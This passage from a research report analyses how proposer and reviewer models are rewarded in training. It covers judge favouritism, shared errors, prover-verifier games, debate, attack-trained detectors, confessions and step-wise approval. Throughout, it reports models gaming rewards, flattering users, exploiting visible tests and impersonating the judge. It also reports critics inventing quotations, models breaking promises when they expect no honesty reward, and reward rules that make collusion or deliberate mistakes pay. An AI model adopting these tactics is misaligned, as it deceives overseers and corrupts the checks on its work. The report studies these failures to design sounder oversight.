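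A penalty for accepting harmful work can reverse this incentive, but the right size depends on *p*, which varies between tasks and during training. A very heavy penalty also lets a few events dominate the updates, as the rare large fines did in Wang and colleagues' audits. *PROVE* instead proposes a reward based on the rules of the review, which makes rejecting unsupported work the best choice whatever *p* is.

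### Paying the reviewer to object

Economists have studied this problem in law enforcement. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), Gary Becker and George Stigler asked how to stop officials from taking bribes to ignore offences. They suggested paying enforcers for successful enforcement, or paying them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose a lot if dismissed for corruption.

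Rewarding the reviewer for catching real flaws works in the example if the reward is large enough. Suppose the reviewer still earns 1 point for an undisputed proposal but now earns 1.5 for catching a real flaw. This changes only the bottom right cell of the table, where the reviewer's reward rises from −0.1 to 1.4. The reviewer then earns more by checking a flawed proposal than by passing it, so a flawed proposal with no objection is no longer an equilibrium.

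In general, the reviewer's reward for a catch has to exceed its reward for an undisputed proposal plus the effort of checking, a total of 1.1 points here. Agarwal and colleagues find the corresponding condition for a reviewer that gets no reward for passing an answer. In their game, misaligned answers with no audits are an equilibrium when the reward for a catch is no greater than the cost of an audit.

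Some proposals are still flawed under the new reward, because a reviewer that never finds a flaw does better to stop checking. As in the inspection game, the models end up mixing their choices. The proposer writes flawed work 20% of the time and the reviewer checks 20% of proposals, so 16% of all proposals are flawed and go unchecked. Raising the reward for a catch to 3 points reduces that share to 4%. The developer also has to confirm that each flaw is real, or the reviewer could earn the reward by objecting to everything.

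Becker and Stigler's high wage has no direct counterpart in training, since a model has no job to lose and learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every verdict. The developer has to create the loss by auditing some of the proposals the reviewer passed and penalising missed flaws. Suppose the reviewer earns 1 point for any verdict, and the developer audits a tenth of passed proposals and deducts 2 points for each missed flaw. The reviewer then loses 0.2 points on average by passing a flawed proposal unchecked, but only 0.1 by checking it.

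Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) considers what happens if a worker can pay a supervisor to hide evidence the supervisor has found from their employer. To prevent this, the employer must pay the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker would pay to hide it. In the example, a proposer whose work is flawed gains 1 point if the reviewer stays silent. If the proposer could give that point to the reviewer, the reward for catching the flaw would have to be more than 2.1 points instead of 1.1.

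Models can't transfer reward to each other during training, but a developer creates a similar situation by training both on their combined reward. With the original rewards, flawed work that passes unchecked earns the pair 2 points, while sound work earns at most 1.8. Raising the reward for a catch above 2.1 creates another problem, because the pair then earns most when the proposer writes flaws for the reviewer to find. With the original rewards, an outside audit would make sound work the better choice for the pair if the expected loss from an unreported flaw exceeded 0.2 points.

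### A fixed bonus, a steeper return and a shared error

Favouritism and shared blind spots can occur without any reward for silence. They are more likely when two models are related, for example by coming from the same company or learning from the same text. The harm depends on what the relationship changes.

The reviewer might add a fixed bonus to the score of everything a related proposer writes. This matters when the principal uses scores to choose between models, or accepts any proposal above a certain score. If scores follow a bell curve and half of a proposer's proposals would pass without the bonus, a bonus of 0.13 standard deviations raises the share that pass to about 55%. But the bonus has no effect on training that compares each answer only with the same proposer's other answers, because they all receive it.

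A reviewer related to the proposer might instead give more credit for each additional bit of padding or false confidence, and the harm would then grow with training. Suppose that rent, the part of a score gain not backed by better quality, is 40% of the gain with an unrelated reviewer and 60% with a related one. After a score gain of 0.5 standard deviations, real quality has risen by 0.3 with the unrelated reviewer and 0.2 with the related one, a gap of 0.1. After a gain of 2, it has risen by 1.2 and 0.8, a gap of 0.4.

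When a proposer and reviewer share an error, the reviewer passes certain mistakes that an equally accurate but unrelated reviewer would catch. This can happen without raising the proposer's average score or giving it anything to exploit. Subtracting a constant from the score doesn't help, because the developer doesn't know which verdicts are wrong. Asking the same reviewer again probably won't help much either.

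### Family ties in a controlled test

Wang and colleagues looked for both a fixed bonus and a steeper return in the testbed they used to measure rent. They first used best-of-n selection, which involves no training. Proposers from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families each wrote 256 answers to 1,000 prompts, and reviewers from all three families scored them.

Reviewers gave answers from their own model family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more rent than reviewers from other families gave them. This bonus was already 0.11 to 0.14 with a single answer, before any selection, and it hardly changed as the number of answers rose to 256. Part of it may come from familiarity, because every reviewer overrated text to which its own base model assigned high probability. After controlling for real quality, Wang and colleagues found an average bonus of 0.06. The bonus ranged from 0.11 for Llama to −0.05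 for OLMo, so not every family favoured itself.

To find out whether a related reviewer was also easier to exploit, they trained Qwen and Llama proposers with reinforcement learning. They compared the pairings at equal optimisation pressure, meaning that each proposer had moved equally far from its starting behaviour. The capture index, the share of the score gain that is rent, was:

| Proposer | Qwen reviewer | Llama reviewer |
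|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Llama | 0.45 | 0.17 |

A negative index means that real quality rose more than the reviewer's score. The Qwen reviewer had the higher index with both proposers, by about the same amount. A researcher who trained only the Qwen proposer would therefore conclude that a related reviewer is easier to exploit, while one who trained only the Llama proposer would conclude the opposite.

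The average index for the two related pairings was therefore almost the same as for the two mixed ones, with a difference of +0.002 (95% interval −0.100 to 0.101). Being related to the reviewer gave the proposers no measurable extra leverage, although the interval doesn't rule out an effect of up to about 0.1. Under best-of-n selection at the same pressure, the difference was −0.030, which slightly favours related reviewers. The fixed bonus remained after reinforcement learning, at 0.13 standard deviations.

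The amount of data used to train the reviewer mattered far more than whether it was related to the proposer. When each reviewer chose the best of 64 answers, the average capture index was 0.42 for reviewers trained on 5,000 pairs of answers, 0.25 for those trained on 20,000 and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000. The difference between related and unrelated reviewers never exceeded 0.027. If these results hold for models larger than the 1 to 2 billion parameters tested here, developers should usually choose a well-trained reviewer from the proposer's family over a poorly trained one from another family.

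### Favouritism through training data

All the reviewers in that testbed learned from the same answer pairs, which the three model families had written in equal shares, so being in the same family meant only sharing a base model. In practice, developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, so models from different companies can also be related.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this connection in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these student models against each other.

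Their leakage score measures how much more often a judge prefers its own student than the average of the two judges does. For example, if a student wins 62% of comparisons with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other teacher, the average is 50% and the score is 24%. For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

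| Judge's relationship to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| That model had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from another series by the same company | 2.8% |

The effect wasn't universal, as the score was close to zero between students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. It also depended on the training method. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the large models only indicated which of two answers was better, instead of writing answers for the student to imitate.

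The judges don't seem to have favoured their students by recognising them, since they did about as well as chance when asked to identify their own students' answers. But the answers carried traces of the teacher, and a small classifier correctly identified which of the three teachers had trained a student 82% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits, the leakage score for one pair of teachers fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Hiding the author's name would therefore not be enough to prevent the bias, because the judge responds to style.

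A bias that consistently favours one group of models is comparatively easy to correct if the developer has some reliable judgements to check against. In a separate test on human-labelled comparisons, GPT-4's errors favoured its students by 17.8 percentage points. Adjusting its scores with a held-out set of examples reduced this to 7.3 points.

### Errors that both models make

Shared errors are harder to correct, and they also occur between models with no known relationship. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models with more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of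 the time, compared with 13% by chance.

If a proposer and a reviewer tend to make the same errors, the reviewer could pass more of the proposer's mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that each gets 80% of four-option questions right and the reviewer passes any answer that matches its own. If their errors are unrelated, the reviewer is wrong on a fifth of the questions the proposer gets wrong and picks the same wrong option on a third of those, so it passes about 7% of the proposer's errors. If it is instead wrong on half of the questions the proposer gets wrong and picks the same option on 60% of those, it passes 30%. The reviewer is right on 80% of all questions in both cases, so testing it on its own would not reveal the difference.

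Choosing a reviewer from another company reduces the overlap, but perhaps not by much. In the set of 71 models, after Kim and colleagues took accuracy into account, agreement on wrong answers was only 2 percentage points higher for two models from the same company than for two from different companies. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. As models improve, a reviewer from another company may therefore provide a less independent check than one would expect.

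Some of this agreement may come from the test rather than from a weakness in the models. Wrong options vary in plausibility, so two independent models could choose the same one more often than random choice predicts. If the answer key is wrong, two accurate models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. Such questions make up a larger share of a better model's apparent errors.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, marking other models' answers against their own. The judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. A weaker reviewer can therefore approve errors it shares with the proposer and reject correct work.

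### Favouritism or the same mistake twice?

Replacing one overall score with a checklist of specific requirements doesn't remove these problems. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge whether answers met requirements that software could verify. They measured how often each judge wrongly passed a failed requirement in its own work and divided this by the rate for unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

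One set of requirements came from programming problems, where the judge had to decide whether code would pass a particular test. The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for gpt-oss-120b, and between 1.7 and 1.8 for two Claude models, but below 1 for the largest Qwen model. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts, so its high ratio is relative to a very low error rate on other models' code. On simpler requirements, such as using no commas, the ratios were mostly between 1 and 1.5, and few were clearly above 1.

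Pombal and colleagues interpret these ratios as self-preference, but a shared blind spot would produce the same pattern. A model that misunderstands a problem when it writes the code will probably misunderstand it again when it judges the code. To test whether better programmers make errors that are harder for anyone to spot, they compared code of similar difficulty for all twelve judges. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups. General difficulty is therefore an unlikely explanation, but some errors may still be especially hard for GPT-5 to see.

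Other results point more towards favouritism. Judges that were better at recognising their own answers tended to show more self-preference. The bias also appeared in assessments of medical conversations, where many requirements, such as tone, were matters of judgement. Compared with a majority vote of judges from five families, GPT-5 gave itself almost 5 extra points out of 100 and the smallest Gemma model gave itself nearly 11, after adjustment for each judge's overall generosity. The Llama models showed no self-preference.

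Pombal and colleagues expect a judge's self-preference to speed up reward hacking when the judge supplies the reward in training. The reinforcement-learning results from Wang and colleagues are evidence against this for reviewers that share only a base model with the proposer. It could still happen when a model judges its own answers, or when a proposer has been trained on its reviewer's writing.

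Using several reviewers helps reduce favouritism because reviewers from different families favour different models. A majority vote of five reviewers, each from a different family, reduced self-preference on the simpler requirements but didn't eliminate it. But a group of reviewers can't correct a weakness that all of them share. Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen proposer on the lower of the scores from a Qwen and a Llama reviewer. Judges preferred its answers to the starting model's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% when the Qwen reviewer scored alone. The answers also grew to 728 tokens, probably because both reviewers tended to score longer answers higher.

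## Training designs that pay proposer and reviewer differently

When a developer rewards a proposer and a reviewer for the same outcome, both can gain from flawed work. Researchers have tried to prevent this by giving the two models different, often opposed, rewards, or by splitting the proposer's reward into parts that don't affect each other. Most of these designs reduce one distortion but create an incentive for another.

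### Prover-verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) describes a game between a powerful, untrusted proposer and a weaker, trusted reviewer. The reviewer tries to answer a question correctly, while the proposer tries to persuade it of a particular answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A reviewer that believed every argument would often be wrong, so it should learn to rely only on what it can check. In theory, the game works best if the reviewer commits to a way of checking before the proposer responds, because it then needs a method that no later argument can fool.

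*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models solving school mathematics problems. A prompt assigns the proposer either a helpful role, in which it should write a correct solution that the reviewer accepts, or a sneaky role, in which it should write an incorrect one that the reviewer accepts. The reviewer is a much smaller model that learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The proposer then trains against this reviewer, its new solutions are added to the training data, and the next round begins with a new reviewer.

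The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem and role. A solution that scores below average earns −1. One that scores above average earns the difference if it fits the role, and loses the difference if it doesn't. An invented group of four helpful solutions shows the effect:

| Helpful proposer's solution | Score relative to the average | Reward |
|---|---|---|
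| Correct and convincing | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Wrong and convincing | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong and slightly convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct and unconvincing | −4.0 | −1.0 |

A correct solution that fails to convince the reviewer can therefore receive less reward than a wrong one that partly convinces it. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule because an alternative that put correctness first worked worse. They suspect that under that alternative the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the reviewer could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

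The researchers designed the game to produce solutions that people can check. When they trained a proposer for correctness alone, its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them. After several rounds of the game, the contractors judged the helpful solutions about as well as they had judged the starting model's, although the proposer had become much more accurate. Training the proposer to write for a small model therefore also helped people, even though the training used no human judgements of clarity.

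The proposer in the game solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only for correctness, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

The smaller reviewers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky proposers to attack the reviewer from each round. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a reviewer a hundredth of the proposer's size, measured by training computation. Reviewers a thousandth of the proposer's size took several rounds to become that robust. A reviewer as large as the proposer didn't become more robust at all, possibly because a model of the same size can more easily imitate the reviewer's mistakes.

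The sneaky role creates a new problem by training a model to write errors that are hard to see. In later rounds, GPT-4 rated more of each sneaky solution as sound and people caught fewer of the errors, though the human result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Both roles share the same weights, so a developer who deploys the helpful proposer deploys a model that has also been trained to deceive. The method also requires problems with known answers, where a developer needs a reviewer least.

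Kim and Lee try to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the proposer in two. They train a solver for correctness alone and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, keeps the solver's answer but rewrites the solution in a form the reviewer can check. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a proposer trained in their version of the ordinary game got only 22.3%. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit because the ordinary proposer had to write its proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could also explain its low accuracy. They didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check.

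The solver gets 43% of the problems wrong, and the translator then has to present the wrong answer. Under the reward rule, with four translations per problem, a translation of a wrong answer loses at most about 1.7 points if it convinces the reviewer more than average, and 2 points if it convinces the reviewer less than average. The translator therefore does best by making the wrong answer slightly more convincing than average. A translation may also give an argument that the solver never used, so people can check it to learn whether the answer is right, but not how the solver reached it.

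### A reviewer trained against an attacker

A developer can also train a proposer to exploit errors in the reward, use it only to train the reviewer, and then discard it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) rewarded one model for finding answers that a reward model overrates, while training a detector to recognise those answers from the reward model's internal activity. They then froze the detector and trained a new proposer, reducing its reward whenever the detector classed an answer as probably overrated. The paper calls the detector an auditor, although it checks every answer rather than a sample.

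The results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three small models tested, were:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | Reward with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average length of answers, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Programs that exploit the visible tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Programs that pass held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

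The detector helped more than the attacker's examples did on their own. When Beigi and colleagues used those examples to retrain the reward model instead, sycophancy was 43.1% and exploitation of the tests was 32.3%. But even with the detector, the proposer exploited the tests almost five times as often as before training.

At the best settings, the detector misclassified between 4% and 9% of answers. Genuine answers kept about 80% of their reward, while exploitative ones kept 5% to 7%. Giving the detector more influence reduced exploitation further but also suppressed genuine answers, so the design can make a model too cautious, just as a heavy penalty from an unreliable reviewer can.

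The attacker's behaviour also transferred from one problem to another. An attacker trained only to exploit programming tests became more sycophantic, with the rate rising from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in its reward encouraged this. Detectors transferred less well between these two problems. Training with a sycophancy detector reduced test exploitation only from 61.3% to 48.2%.

### Debate and arguments too complex to check

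In debate, a critic earns reward by persuading a judge that the proposer's answer is wrong. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise work they couldn't check unaided. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, the proposer defends the function, and the critic then disputes a single call to a library. Eventually the judge only has to check which version of the library the program uses.

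A dishonest proposer can defeat this process with an obfuscated argument, which breaks a false claim into subclaims so difficult that nobody can find the wrong one. If the critic has to name the one false subclaim among twenty, it may know that the argument fails somewhere but can only guess where, and will be right one time in twenty. Such arguments arose on their own in earlier experiments, so training could plausibly produce them.

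Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with prover-estimator debate, in which the critic estimates the probability that each subclaim is true instead of having to find the false one. The proposer must then pick one estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. In the example, the proposer can't identify the false subclaim either, so it can't reliably find a mistaken estimate. The critic wins if neither model can find a fault. Under certain assumptions, an honest critic can win this way on average with about as much computation as the proposer.

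Under these rules, some correct arguments also lose. Suppose an argument depends on 100 independent steps, and the critic rates each as 99% likely instead of certain. The chance that all of them hold is then about 37%. The judge can't distinguish a correct argument this fragile from an obfuscated one, so the rules reject both. A proposer trained this way would have reason to prefer arguments with some redundancy, such as a program supported by many overlapping tests.

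This result is purely theoretical. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in its main theorem. The error came from the definition of how sensitive an argument could be to small changes in the estimates.

### What happens when models train by debating

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training debaters to win helped a judge answer questions about a story when it could read only quotations from it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested debate with a judge that was less able than the debaters, rather than less informed. They trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both proposer and critic on competition-style mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with fixed weights. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

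The judge voted eight times on each answer. If six votes favoured the proposer, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The two rewards always added up to 1, apart from penalties for format and length, so the pair couldn't both gain by tacitly colluding to let a flawed answer pass. But the critic was also rewarded for every vote it won against a correct answer, so it gained as much by misleading the judge as by informing it.

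Without a critic, the proposer learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the impersonation didn't appear, and the judge's verdicts remained about as accurate as before. The proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from known answers. The gain of about two percentage points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which probably matters more because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training. Debate took longer to reach that peak, partly because half of the training went to the critic.

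Adapting the critic during training seems to matter, because preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs without one. A frozen critic is another fixed target, so the proposer can learn what it misses.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, its criticisms became much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers stopped this by limiting criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. They regard such exploitation as the default outcome of debate training without restrictions of this kind. However, the limit may leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

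Telling the critic to be honest didn't change what it learned. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded and complained about trivial ambiguities, just like a critic told to argue against every solution. Similarly, a proposer told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and became about as accurate as the others. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because training might not remove a harmful goal that a model had learned more deeply.

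When the researchers weakened the judge by not letting it reason before its verdict and limiting its response to 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Letting the proposer reply to the critic made the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought its accuracy close to that of the ordinary judge without a reply, although both debaters had become more aggressive.

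A separate experiment by Wells and colleagues had a less favourable result. Kenton and colleagues report that its proposers became more accurate but its critics increasingly misled the judge with false objections. They attribute the difference partly to the experiment's easier problems, which the starting model could already mostly solve and judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which does not train the debaters, identifies two conditions under which a critic helps. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, add that the judge must be capable enough. A developer therefore can't make up for a very weak judge just by using a stronger critic.

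### Critics that earn reward for better revisions

A critic can instead earn reward for helping the proposer. *ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic for a model that detects sarcasm in pictures paired with text. A frozen copy of the proposer uses the criticism to revise its answer, and the critic earns reward if the revision is verifiably better. This is meant to discourage generic criticism that sounds thorough but doesn't improve the answer.

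*ProCrit* also rewards the critic for giving correct proposals high scores and wrong ones low scores. For a score *s* between 0 and 1, the reward is *s* − 1 if the proposal is correct and 1 − *s* if it is wrong. When a proposal has a 60% chance of being correct, the expected reward is 0.2 × (*s* − 1), so the critic does best by giving it a score of 1, as if it were certainly correct. Penalising the squared error instead would make 0.6 the best score.

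Rewarding improvements alone also does nothing to discourage false alarms. A comment that leads the proposer to spoil a correct answer earns the same as one that changes nothing. *ReCrit* (2026) addresses this by giving separate values to the four possible outcomes of criticism. The numbers in the last column are invented:

| Before criticism | After criticism | Reward rule | Example value |
|---|---|---|---|
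| Wrong | Right | Large reward | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | Small reward | +0.3 |
| Right | Wrong | Large penalty | −1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Small penalty | −0.1 |

These values determine how sure a critic should be before it objects. Suppose that an objection repairs a share *k* of wrong answers and always spoils a right one. Objecting pays if

*chance of wrong ÷ chance of right > (reward for keeping a right answer + penalty for spoiling it) ÷ (k × (reward for a repair + penalty for staying wrong))*

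With the example values and *k* at 0.5, the critic should object only if the answer is more than 70% likely to be wrong. If the penalty for staying wrong rises from 0.1 to 1, the threshold drops to 57%, so the critic misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. *ReCrit* keeps this penalty small so that the model doesn't learn to revise answers blindly.

If this reward also affects the first answer, it can encourage deliberate mistakes, as any bonus for corrected errors can. With the example values, a right answer that stays right earns 0.3, while a wrong answer earns 0.45 on average if criticism corrects it half the time.

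*MADA-RL* (2026) compares a critic's answer with those of several proposers. To calculate the critic's training signal, it takes the critic's correctness (1 or 0), subtracts the share of proposers that were right, and doubles the result. If only a quarter of the proposers were right, a correct critic gets 1.5. If they were all right, a correct critic gets 0 and a wrong one gets −2. The signal therefore most strongly encourages the critic to find answers that the proposers missed, and penalises it most for departing from a correct consensus. On any problem, a right answer earns 2 points more than a wrong one, so the critic gains nothing by disagreeing for its own sake.

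Training can be slow when a critic's reward depends on how another model responds. Kenton and colleagues trained critics on fixed solutions with known answers. A critic learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for its own verdict, but progressed much more slowly when rewarded for leading a frozen judge to the true verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its votes were noisy. Critics that depend on a proposer's revision could have the same difficulty, since Yang and colleagues found that proposers often left their answers unchanged after valid criticism.

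### Separate rewards for honest self-report

The proposer often has the best information about its own shortcuts, but it has little reason to report them if that lowers its reward. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes OpenAI's 2025 work on confessions, in which the model completes its task and then writes a confession. The reward for honesty in the confession doesn't depend on how well the task went. The trained models' confessions seldom failed to report misbehaviour.

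An invented example shows why the separation matters. A proposer earns 1 point if its program passes the tests, even by cheating, and 0.5 points for an honest report. Suppose that the developer could also deduct 0.8 points for cheating that the proposer admits:

| What the proposer does | Separate rewards | Admitted cheating loses 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and admits it | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Cheats and denies it | 1.0 | 1.0 |
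| Fails honestly and reports it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The proposer does best by cheating under both schemes, but separate rewards make it better off admitting the cheating, while the deduction makes it better off denying it. The developer can therefore learn about misbehaviour from confessions, but confessing doesn't make misbehaviour any less rewarding. To discourage it, the developer has to act on that information, for example by repairing the tests so that cheating no longer passes them. The example also assumes that whoever scores the report can recognise a false denial. Otherwise, the proposer could earn the honesty reward for a convincing lie.

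The honesty learned this way may extend to other tasks. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models on 770 examples of models admitting their own factual errors, without a reward for each report. Questioning the trained models then revealed almost all of the hidden objectives that their instructions had given them, while questioning untrained models or using another model as a monitor revealed almost none.

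Training a model to confess could also make it worse at its main task, because the same weights produce both the answer and the confession. *Split Personality Training* raises this concern and puts the honest reporter in a separate set of weights. These are switched off while the model does the task, so training them can't change how the model does it.

Models may also be honest only because they expect a reward for it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave copies of models from the development of OpenAI's o3 opposite beliefs about their grader. Some believed the grader rewarded honesty while the company's leaders wanted the task completed, and others believed the reverse. A copy from late in reinforcement learning broke its promises in 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed the opposite. The belief made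 little difference to a copy from earlier in training. A reward for confessions could therefore produce a model that confesses only when it expects a grader to read the confession.

### Approval for each step

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action can gain credit from everything that happens later. A proposer that works in several steps can therefore learn to take early steps that weaken a later review. In *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", each step instead receives its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how much the step improves future prospects. What actually happens later doesn't affect that reward.

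For example, suppose a coding model writes the tests first and the program second, and a reviewer accepts any program that passes. The overseer also judges the tests when the model writes them. The numbers are invented:

| First step | Chance that the program passes later | Overseer's approval of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Weak tests | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The model does best by writing weak tests if the first step is rewarded for the final result, and by writing thorough ones if that step is rewarded only for the overseer's approval. Under approval alone, the model can still look ahead in ways that the overseer recognises as useful, but it has no reason to learn a plan whose benefits the overseer can't see.

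This also limits the design. If an unusual first step would raise the chance of a good program to 0.9 but the overseer gives it an approval score of only 0.2, training will discourage it. The model can also still try to impress the overseer within a single step. *MONA* accepts these limitations because single-step reward hacking should be easier to address than manipulation spread over many steps.

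Step-wise approval could also reduce the rescue effect, for the same reason that scoring a draft before the reviewer repairs it could. This works only if the overseer judges the draft as it stands. An overseer that expects the reviewer to repair the draft might approve a careless one.

### Designs and the distortions they affect

Few researchers have tested these designs for distortions beyond those they were trying to reduce, and evidence on abstention and care is especially scarce. In the table, "lower" and "higher" describe measured effects. "Should" and "could" describe effects that follow from the reward rule but have not been tested directly, and a dash means there is no evidence.

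| Design | Unearned score | Hidden faults | Correct work rejected | Less care | Collusion | Too much abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game | Lower | Higher in the sneaky role | Could be higher | – | Should be lower | – |
| Detector trained against an attacker | Lower | – | Higher if the detector has too much influence | – | – | – |
| Debate | Lower | – | Higher without a word limit | – | Should be lower | – |
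| Critic rewarded for revisions | – | – | Should be lower if spoiling loses reward | Could be higher | Should be lower | – |
| Separate reward for self-report | – | Lower | – | – | – | – |
| Approval for each step | Should be lower across steps, but not within one | Should be lower | Could be higher | Should be lower | – | – |

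## Where the comparison with courts and regulators holds and fails

Fox and Stephenson derived the bailout effect from assumptions about leaders, voters and judges. An AI proposer and reviewer meet some of these assumptions only if the developer sets up training in a certain way, and they don't meet others. Each difference makes a bailout effect either more or less likely.

### Ambition and a stake in the result

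The bailout effect works only on leaders who want the right policy as well as re-election. For a proposer, reward for looking competent corresponds to winning votes, and reward for correct finished work corresponds to getting the right policy. A reviewer that gives confident answers high scores, for example, rewards looking competent. The bailout effect can occur in a proposer only if it is rewarded for correct work, and only if that reward depends at least partly on the version the reviewer has repaired.

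Leaders in the court model posture to win votes, but a proposer with no such ambition can still gain by taking less care, because it saves effort when its reward includes a deduction for long answers. This makes a rescue effect more likely than the court model alone would suggest.

Voters also have to infer whether a leader is competent, which the leader already knows. A reward model usually scores each answer separately, with no record of the proposer's earlier work, so the proposer can't build a reputation. The proposer may still score higher by sounding confident if the people whose judgements trained the reward model took confidence as a sign of knowledge.

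### What the voter finds out

In the court model, two things limit posturing: voters see the judge's rulings, and they give leaders less credit for bold policies once incompetent leaders adopt them more often. In training, the reward signal takes the voters' place, and it may neither reflect the reviewer's rulings nor discount bold proposals in this way.

The worked example from the court model shows how much this could matter. The last three rows extend it to voters who know less or don't learn:

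| The voter | Incompetent leaders who posture | Final policies that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 7.7% | 12.3% |
| Sees the proposal and the ruling | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| Sees the proposal but not the ruling | 17.4% | 13.9% |
| Sees only the final policy | 24.6% | 14.2% |
| Sees both, but keeps the opinions formed before the judge arrived | 100% | 18.0% |

A rescue effect is more likely if the developer rewards only the repaired answer, like the voter who sees only the final policy, and less likely if the developer records each repair and deducts reward for it. After deployment, the user may take the voter's place, but a user's opinion can affect the proposer's weights only if the developer trains on it. Some users also can't tell that a reviewer has intervened. Microsoft's Critique feature, for example, revises a report before the user sees anything.

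The last row describes a frozen reward model, which keeps giving confident detail the same score however often the detail is false. Posturing doesn't become less rewarding as it spreads, so nothing stops it at 14.2%. In Wang and colleagues' testbed, training against the frozen Qwen reviewer didn't stop proposers from inventing details. Nobody repaired their answers, so this is evidence only that a frozen reviewer doesn't restrain posturing. Retraining the reviewer on the proposer's latest answers would make it more like a voter who learns.

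### Independence and knowledge

The judge in the court model has no stake in the election and gathers separate information about the case. Two models trained on much the same text are less independent of each other. Ali, who used the same model as proposer and reviewer, lists correlated errors among the experiment's limitations.

Shared errors make a rescue effect less likely, because the proposer has more reason to take care when the reviewer repairs fewer of its errors. In the earlier example, the proposer stopped taking care when the reviewer repaired 70% of errors. Suppose the reviewer still repairs 70% on a general test but only half of this proposer's errors, because the two models share blind spots. Taking care then gains the proposer 0.15 points instead of 0.09. That is more than the 0.1 points the proposer loses by taking care, so it does better by being careful.

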